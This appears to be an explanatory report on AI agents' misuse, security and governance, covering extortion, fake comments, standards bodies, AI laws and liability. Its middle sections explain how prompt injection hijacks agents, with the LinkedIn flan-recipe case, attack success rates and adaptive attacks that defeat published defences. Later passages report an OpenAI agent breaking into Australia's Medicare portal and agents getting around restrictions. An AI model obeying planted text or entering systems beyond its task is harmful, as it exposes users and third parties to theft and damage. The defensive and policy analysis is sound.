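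Agents can handle much of the work of data theft and extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. The agent helped decide which data to take and how much to ask for.

Language models can make fake accounts hold convincing conversations. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a victim of abuse. The researchers reported that no user had suggested that the comments might be AI-written. People reviewed the comments before posting them, so the experiment did not test fully automatic accounts.

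Public bodies had trouble with mass submissions before agents existed. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation were fake. One college student had filed 7.7 million of them under invented names.

Many of the fake comments in that consultation repeated the same wording, which made them easier to spot, but AI can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and a simple bot submitted them. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received. People who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency, which removed the fake comments.

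An agent can both write and file submissions, so flooding an office with them now takes less skill. No public body appears to publish a count of submissions from agents, and such a count would be hard to interpret because someone who struggles to write may use an agent to file a sincere objection. An office that rejects AI-written text would therefore silence some of the people it most needs to hear from. It may be better to judge submissions by their arguments and ignore how many there are. Mass submissions would then be less persuasive, but staff would still have to read them or find a reliable way to group similar ones.

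### Why planted text can take over an agent

An attacker may be able to take over an agent without breaking into any system, by putting instructions in a web page or email the agent opens. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and the contents of each page or email as one stream of text. Labels within the stream indicate where each part came from, and the model is trained to give the user's request priority over a web page. But neither guarantees that the model will treat the words on a page purely as information. If those words look enough like an instruction, the model may follow them.

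Databases used to have a similar problem, because text typed into a form could act as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models don't separate the two, and adding a separation would be hard because users often want an agent to act on what it reads, such as a landlord's requests in an email.

In 2025, Cameron Mattis, a sales executive, gave a harmless demonstration by adding a line to his LinkedIn profile to ask any language model reading it to include a flan recipe in its message to him. He later received a recruiting email that contained one. The sender presumably used software that read profiles and wrote the emails, but couldn't reliably distinguish facts about Mattis from requests by him.

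The damage from a misused agent depends on what it can do. Software that only writes emails may produce a strange one, but an agent with access to a bank account or a company's files could send money or data to a stranger. Attackers already use prompt injection and exploit weak access controls to attack companies' AI systems, according to *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on a report from Google's security firm Mandiant.

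### How often it works

When Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome against planted instructions in August 2025, the attacks worked 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, the company had reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with newer safeguards, which it said was still a meaningful risk. The two tests used different attacks, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than it looks.

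The risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of each one. Anthropic also published results for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. These results are from 2025 and newer models probably resist better, but if 10,000 agents read a page with planted instructions and only 1% follow them, the attacker still gains control of 100 agents.

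Tests can also make a defence look better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had very low attack success rates in their original tests. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the testers knew how it worked and tried to defeat it.

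### Defences and their limits

Training and filters make attacks less likely to work, but they can't guarantee that any particular attack will fail. Other defences restrict what happens after the model obeys planted text, on the assumption that it sometimes will.

One such defence, called CaMeL, comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best-reviewed hotel in Lyon and email its name to a friend.

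1. A first model reads only the user's request and writes a plan: read the reviews, pick a hotel, email the name to the friend.
2. A second model reads the reviews and picks a hotel. It can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks each step against security rules.

Text planted in a review could still make the second model pick a bad hotel, but it couldn't add a step that emails the user's files to a stranger. In a standard test, this design completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84%. It suits tasks that can be planned in advance, but it is harder to use when the next step depends on what a page says, as it often does when an agent browses an unfamiliar site.

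Operators can also limit an agent's powers. Simon Willison points out that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private information, reads material from strangers and can send messages. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads a user's email could draft replies but not send them. A hijacked agent that can't send anything might still do other harm, such as deleting files.

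A person can also approve important actions. The FBI recommends human sign-off on payments as a defence against AI attacks in general (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Sign-off would also catch some payments by hijacked agents, if the person checks where the money is going.

### Which measures reach which misuse

Most proposed measures work mainly against one of the two kinds of misuse.

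| Measure | Against people who direct harmful agents | Against outsiders who hijack an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks by model providers | Reach customers of hosted models, but not people who run open models | Help little, because the account holder is honest |
| Identification at websites | Can limit fake accounts and mass submissions, but rarely stops break-ins | Helps little, because the hijacked agent has valid credentials |
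| Faster patching | Closes many of the known flaws that attackers use | Fixes the software around the model, but not the model's tendency to obey planted text |
| Limits on capable open models | Could deny attackers future models, but not copies they already have | Help little, because the victim's own agent does the harm |

**Account checks** have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and the company considers more context when monitoring them. This should help when someone splits an attack into requests that each look innocent. But a customer of an illegal reseller uses someone else's account, so the provider may be checking the wrong person.

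Web Bot Auth and similar schemes, which let agents identify themselves by signing their requests, do little against attackers, who have no reason to sign. Refusing unsigned agents wouldn't stop agents that pose as human visitors. Break-ins also often exploit a flaw in the server before the site checks whether to allow the request.

A hijacked agent's requests carry a genuine signature from a reputable operator and perhaps a genuine token from the user. The signature correctly identifies who sent the request but doesn't show that an attacker chose it. The site can still use the signature to trace the agent afterwards, and the operator can then look for the planted text that hijacked it.

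Identification helps more when the harm depends on pretending to be many people. A public body could accept only one submission per verified person. That rule would have made it much harder for a student to file 7.7 million comments, but it would also disadvantage people who have good reasons to comment anonymously, such as employees who criticise their own industry.

**Faster patching** works regardless of which model an attacker uses or whether the attacker can be identified. It is probably the most useful of the four measures against the break-ins seen so far, but it is becoming more work. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, tells organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that have gone unnoticed for years, The Record reports. Patching doesn't fix a weak password or a forgotten key, so CISA also advises organisations to put fewer systems on the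 internet and give each account only the permissions it needs.

Limits on open models would have to come before release, because a downloaded model would be as hard to recall as ARTEX, the open-source framework at the centre of the FBI's warnings. ARTEX appeared in July 2026 and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. By late November, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to security researchers, but the removal didn't stop the program from spreading. Limits would also deprive defenders of models that they can run privately on their own sensitive code.

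None of the four measures helps the owner of a hijacked agent much. The owner depends mostly on the operator, which decides how the agent handles text from strangers and which actions need approval.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. In July, the agency announced plans for a national defence system that would use AI agents, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

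Defenders are already finding many more flaws. UK government teams that tested leading models on their own systems found 407 problems, some critical. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation as of 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but this doesn't establish that exploitation has risen overall, because some attackers may have switched from older tools.

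Counts of attempted attacks can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining an advantage. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 5% succeed, resulting in 50 break-ins. If agents raise the number of attempts to 5,000 while better defences cut the success rate to 1%, there are still 50 break-ins. To find out who is gaining, researchers would need to follow a random sample of organisations, including small ones, and record successful break-ins and their cost. They would also need to look for break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed.

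The time between a fix and an attack would be another useful measure. If attackers typically exploit a flaw 10 days after a fix comes out and organisations take 30 days to install it, the organisations are exposed for 20 days. If AI lets attackers exploit the flaw in 1 day and organisations install the fix in 10, the exposure falls to 9 days. Defenders would be better off even though attackers became ten times as fast and defenders only three times as fast.

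An experiment could separate the two effects. AISI could rebuild Zero Energy with a human security team defending it, then run the test with agents helping only the attackers, only the defenders, both or neither. If attackers succeeded more often when both sides had agents than when neither did, agents would help attackers more than defenders on that network. The test would need to limit the defenders' budget, since most organisations can't afford the security team of a large bank.

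## Who can set and enforce rules for agents

Many of the safeguards in the previous sections depend on someone having the power to require them. A hotel can cap bookings on its own site, but it can't make an operator keep records, answer complaints or pay for 29 empty rooms. The bodies that write technical rules for agents mostly can't enforce them. Courts and regulators have that power, but the newest AI laws mainly concern how companies develop models and cover little of how an agent behaves on someone else's website.

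### Technical standards and the July 2026 vote

The IETF can't fine a company that ignores one of its standards or cut off its traffic. A standard becomes hard to avoid only when others require it, as large CDNs might with signed requests, or when a government writes it into law.

In July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to set up a working group, called agentproto, for communication between agents. Krishnan (2026) requested the session in *Agent Communication Protocols*. Supporters of the group gave the example of a traveller who tells an assistant to cancel the hotel for a business trip but keep the flight. The message has to reach the hotel's agent, perhaps through several other agents, without affecting the flight booking. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, treats each request separately, so it doesn't keep track of such a task. The supporters proposed a new layer between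 agent protocols such as MCP and the protocols that move data.

The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The table shows six of them, taken from the IETF's draft minutes (2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
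| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The IETF can revise a charter before approving it, so people could support the group while rejecting its scope. Several speakers wanted the group to attempt less. Ted Hardie suggested concentrating on how the context of a task passes from one party to the next. Stephen Farrell worried that agents would have to pass around very complicated permissions, which nobody had shown they could do safely. He suggested waiting for others to produce a working example.

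At the IETF, a steering group of senior engineers decides whether to approve a group's charter. The show of hands was a non-binding measure of opinion in the room, which the chairs then took to a mailing list. Some press reports mistook it for a decision. Forkast, a news site, wrote that participants "voted 154-51 to charter" the group.

The 154 supporters were about 42% of the 368 people on the IETF's attendance list. The 42 people willing to implement the protocols may matter more, since a standard has no effect unless someone implements it.

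The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda for an auditing session there lists agentproto as related work, and another group's October charter names it as an example of a working group. These references suggest the effort was still under way, but they don't show that the steering group had approved a charter for agentproto or that the dispute over scope had ended.

Participants in the auditing session discussed whether to form a group and did not present technical solutions. Topics included how logging differs from auditing and how to protect privacy. A standard audit record could help a hotel find out why Maria's agent made 30 bookings, but someone would still have to require operators to keep it.

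Participants at the July session had also asked who would be responsible for an agent. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that credentials expire, so an audit months later might not identify the agent's owner. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would let people designate who is legally liable. The minutes contain no answer to either point. A standard could include a field for the responsible person's name, but only the law can hold that person liable.

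### Finding an agent by name

A standards body can leave a lot undecided, as the work on naming and discovery shows. Before Maria's agent can negotiate with a hotel's agent, it has to find the hotel's agent. Domain names solve a similar problem for websites, so several proposals extend the domain name system (DNS) to agents.

One of these, DNS-AID, publishes an agent's details in DNS records under its owner's domain. A simplified lookup might work like this:

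1. Maria's agent already knows the hotel's domain, hotel.example.
2. It asks DNS for the record of booking.hotel.example.
3. The reply gives the address of the hotel's agent and the protocol it uses, such as A2A.
4. Maria's agent checks a signature on the reply, which shows that the record came from the domain's owner and that nobody has changed it.
5. It contacts the hotel's agent and asks which rooms are free.

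The Agent Name Service, another proposal, gives each agent a structured name that includes its provider, function and version. A certificate connects the name to the provider.

Both proposals put some information about what an agent can do into its name. Many DNS engineers object to going much further in this direction, because DNS was built to look up exact names quickly, not to search. Suppose each traveller may or may not require each of ten hotel features, such as parking or a pool. To answer every possible request, DNS would need a separate name for each of the 1,024 combinations, with a current list of matching hotels in every city. Those lists would have no natural owner, since a domain's owner normally controls only its own DNS records.

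These objections came up on 21 July, when the IETF discussed DAWN, a proposed group on discovery. The IETF's slides for the session, *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, described the main use as helping an agent find another agent with specific capabilities. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla asked whether people really expected to search the whole internet for someone who could translate French into English. Jonathan Rosenberg called internet-wide discovery unsolvable and wanted to exclude it. Benjamin Schwartz thought the useful part was closer to asking whether anyone nearby could print a PDF, which existing standards may already handle.

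Accounts of what happened next conflict. Forkast reported that the IETF had deferred DAWN. But APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reported in *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) that there was enough support to keep working towards a group, with a proposal due in November. The accounts differ because the outcome was unclear even to Éric Vyncke, the director responsible for the session. According to the minutes, he finished by saying he was unsure of it, although he was more positive than before.

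The IETF then moved faster than either account suggested. It had approved DAWN's charter by 22 October, and the working group is active. The charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is much narrower than the original proposal. It covers three situations:

- finding agents on a local network, such as all those in a shop
- finding agents within an organisation
- finding the agents of a known partner over the internet, such as all those at example.org

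The group will consider DNS as a basis for this. Its charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, publishing catalogues of their capabilities, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. The design can therefore confirm that a record came from hotel.example, but not that the hotel is honest.

This scope is easier to standardise, but it leaves out search, the function most likely to give someone power over the market. If travellers' agents ask a search service for a hotel in Lyon, whoever runs the service decides which hotels come first. The original proposal, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities*, argued that decentralised discovery would protect the internet from dominance by a few providers. The approved standard may do that for known partners, while large search and AI companies compete to control searches for unknown ones.

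Agents without a domain name are another gap. Steven Mih told the session that many agents have none and asked the group not to make their owners "second class citizens". A programmer who runs an agent at home may not want to buy a domain name.

### What ICANN and the ITU could compel

If agents get names through DNS, ICANN would have some influence over them because it has contracts with the companies that sell and manage domain names. Since 2024, those contracts have required the companies to act on good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or a few other technical abuses. For example, if a criminal's agent collected passwords at booking.example, the domain's registrar would have to act once it had good evidence of this.

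ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate the services that use domain names, or their content, so it couldn't order a registrar to suspend a domain because an agent using that domain overbooked hotels. Suspending a domain also does little to an agent that only visits other people's sites, because the agent doesn't need a domain name to send requests.

A new naming system for agents could need its own authority. *DNS-like Agent Discovery Architecture* (Yao, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with an agent root at the top, registries below it and resolvers that look up names. Two of the four authors work at CNNIC, which manages China's .cn domain. The paper is a draft submitted to the IETF, which anyone can do, so its submission doesn't mean that the IETF supports the idea. If the industry adopted the system, governments and companies would have to agree on who runs the root, a question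 that took decades to settle for domain names.

Some governments might prefer the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are states. Its technical standards are also voluntary unless a country makes them law, but they can still spread widely. For example, the certificates that secure websites follow an ITU standard, X.509, which the IETF adapted for the internet. At the July session on agent communication, Arnaud Taddei suggested using the ITU's work on agents instead of repeating it.

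The ITU gives countries without large technology companies a formal say. Critics worry that it also gives more influence to governments that want to monitor or censor their citizens' internet use. Engineers can join IETF discussions as individuals, but many work for companies that can pay for their time and travel.

### Who controls MCP and A2A

Agents already depend on protocols that AI companies created. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. That foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic set it up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

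The Linux Foundation can't stop anyone from using these protocols, because their licences let people copy and change them freely. Its influence comes from hosting the official versions. If MCP's maintainers required every tool call to name the person responsible for the agent, most developers would probably adopt the change when they updated their software, but an operator could keep the old version or fill in a false name. The rule would be enforced only if popular services rejected calls without a valid name.

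The IETF's chairs said in their slides for the July meeting that they could coordinate with the work on A2A and MCP but "cannot direct it". While supporters of agentproto were designing a layer to manage sessions, MCP's maintainers were removing sessions from their protocol. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already handle context at scale, would rebuild them on an IETF layer.

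The IETF and the projects behind MCP and A2A cooperate to some extent. A member of the MCP project proposed changes to agentproto's charter, and both protocols already use IETF standards such as HTTP and OAuth. Sarker (2026) argues that the IETF should add what the two protocols lack, including discovery across organisations and verifiable chains of delegation. These additions would help a hotel trace a booking through several agents.

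The W3C has a different source of influence, since browsers implement many of its standards. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group has worked on how two agents can authenticate each other, according to minutes that Chang circulated in December 2025. Community groups are open to anyone, and their reports aren't official W3C standards. Flanagan finds less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than the number of new groups might suggest. The larger risk may be that each body leaves it to another to decide who is responsible.

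### Government programmes without legal force

Governments have also published guidance on agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so they can ignore its advice.

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Before deploying an agent, organisations should limit what it can access. They should also keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. For the company that pays 200 invoices a month, that could mean a payment limit and a named employee who approves new bank details.

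Such guidance can gain legal weight indirectly. Governments can require their suppliers to follow it, and courts can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If a widely accepted guide recommends a limit on repeated purchases, an operator that sets no such limit will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, which meets in December 2026, brings together governments, companies, engineers and campaigners. It has less direct power because it doesn't adopt binding rules. Few small countries or civil society groups can follow a dozen separate standards groups, but the forum could help them influence the bodies that do adopt binding rules.

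### Whether the new AI laws reach agents' conduct

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly regulates developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law may not cover an agent that runs on a smaller model, even if it causes serious damage.

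SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers some conduct by agents, including a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But it applies only when there is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mistaken hotel bookings aren't on the law's list of dangerous conduct, and the damage from them would be far below the threshold.

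The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident either. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent broke into a website, but there is no report that it deceived the company.

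SB 53 may still affect such cases indirectly. The framework must address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. If a company promised to monitor its internal agents and didn't, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty would be for breaking the promise, and Services Australia wouldn't receive any of it.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer follows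 its safety framework, which regulators otherwise struggle to verify, but the audits won't help a hotel identify who sent an agent.

The EU AI Act covers more, because it regulates how AI systems are used as well as how models are developed. A company that uses an agent for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, will have duties such as keeping records and having a person oversee the agent, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay these duties. Booking a hotel isn't a high-risk use. Maria would also have no duties as a user, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

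The Act also requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. If Maria's agent phoned the hotel, the receptionist would be entitled to know it was an AI, but the rule probably wouldn't apply if the agent filled in the hotel's web form, because no person would be on the other end. An older Californian law has a similar gap. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, but it doesn't require bots to identify themselves to websites.

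General laws on contracts, fraud, hacking and personal data are the main rules governing agents online. They apply whatever the size of the model an agent uses, but they depend on showing that a person or company did something wrong, which is harder when nobody asked the agent to do what it did.

### Who is liable when nobody asked for it

Nobody can sue software, so a court has to either hold a person or company responsible or leave the loss with the victim. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

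Under contract law, the hotel would probably have a claim against Maria. She authorised an agent to book with the hotel, and the hotel had no obvious way to know she wanted only one room. Her best defence might be that 30 identical bookings in a few minutes should have looked like a mistake. Maria could then try to recover her loss from the operator, but its terms of service may limit what it owes her.

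Without a contract, a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. One traditional test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent:

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the loss

Suppose a limit on repeated bookings would cost an operator $20,000 a year. Without it, one booking task in a million results in 29 unwanted rooms at $150 each, a loss of $4,350. An operator that handles 50 million bookings a year would cause about $217,500 in losses, so leaving out the limit looks careless. One that handles a million would cause $4,350 in losses, and could argue that the limit wasn't worth the cost. A hotel left with the 29 rooms loses the same amount either way, but is less likely to win a claim against the smaller operator.

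The operator must also have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred. This is becoming easier to prove, because AI companies have published detailed accounts of agents retrying, getting around restrictions and entering real systems. An operator that gives an agent broad internet access in 2027 can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the agent breaking into a website.

Many US states also generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The hotel lost income but suffered no injury or physical damage, so its claim against the operator could fail even if the operator was careless. The travellers who went elsewhere have an even weaker claim, since they had no contract with anyone.

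Criminal law is also poorly suited to agents. The main US hacking law generally requires intentional access, and the panel in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated an agent as a tool, not a person. If a customer asks for research on medical spending and the agent breaks into a server, prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone intended the break-in. The case would be stronger if the operator learned about it and let the agent continue.

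The Medicare breach is simpler in one respect, because OpenAI set the task and ran the agent itself, so it had no customer to blame. But the victim was in another country and the measurable loss was small. Australia's government relied mostly on questions in parliament, a review and OpenAI's cooperation.

A legislature could make operators pay for such harm whether or not they were careless, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault from records that only the operator holds. In the hotel example, covering a $4,350 loss once per million tasks would cost less than half a cent per task, which an operator could add to its price.

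Like rollback, this rule might lead users to supervise their agents less. A volunteer who publishes free agent software also couldn't afford to insure everyone who runs it, so the law would have to define who counts as the operator. Strict liability therefore makes most sense for companies that run agents for paying customers. The EU considered a more modest step, a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

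### What governments should build

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, argues that companies will build most of the infrastructure for agents and that governments should fill specific gaps. So far, companies or their employees have created MCP, A2A, x402, Web Bot Auth and the main payment protocols, which supports GovAI's prediction. These companies know the technology, and many have a financial reason to make it work. Card networks lose customers if agents make fraud common, and CDNs can sell websites tools for recognising and charging agents.

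Companies are likely to leave gaps where a service would help people who aren't paying for it. No company earns much by collecting reports of its own agents' accidents, or by finding the travellers who were turned away. Governments could require incident reports, fund research on open standards and supervise the companies that certify agents. They could also provide proof of identity, as they already do with passports. EU countries are due to offer residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. An agent might use one to show, without revealing a name, that a real adult had authorised it.

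The opposing case is that governments can't wait for companies to finish before filling in what is missing, because early design choices last. If the leading protocols have no field for naming a responsible party, every operator and website may later have to change its software to add one. Companies may also build the parts that strengthen their own position, such as a payment system that works only for their customers. A government that waits might then have to negotiate with one dominant company.

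Governments can make lasting mistakes too. A law that required one form of signature in 2025 might have made it harder to adopt the anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes proposed in 2026. A compulsory identity system could also let the state track what people read.

It might work for governments to require outcomes and let engineers choose the methods. For instance, a law could require any company that runs agents for the public to answer complaints within a day, keep transaction records for a year and carry insurance. It wouldn't need to mention MCP or Web Bot Auth. GovAI's division of labour seems right for protocols, which companies have the skill and incentive to develop. It is less convincing for compensation, because companies have little reason to pay strangers voluntarily and only governments can make them.

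| Need | Who can meet it now | What they can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an agent and who sent it | Operators, websites and courts | Operators can sign requests, websites can require a login, and courts can order companies to disclose records | No general duty for agents to identify themselves to websites |
| Stop an agent | Operators, websites, CDNs and courts | Operators can shut down their own agents, websites and CDNs can block visits, and courts can issue orders | Nobody can reliably stop a self-run agent on every site at once |
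| Charge an agent | Websites, often through a CDN | They can withhold a page until the agent pays | Agents that pass for people read for free |
| Compensate a victim | Courts, and sometimes operators, sellers or card companies | Courts can award damages, and companies can offer refunds | Outsiders with small or purely financial losses usually get nothing |
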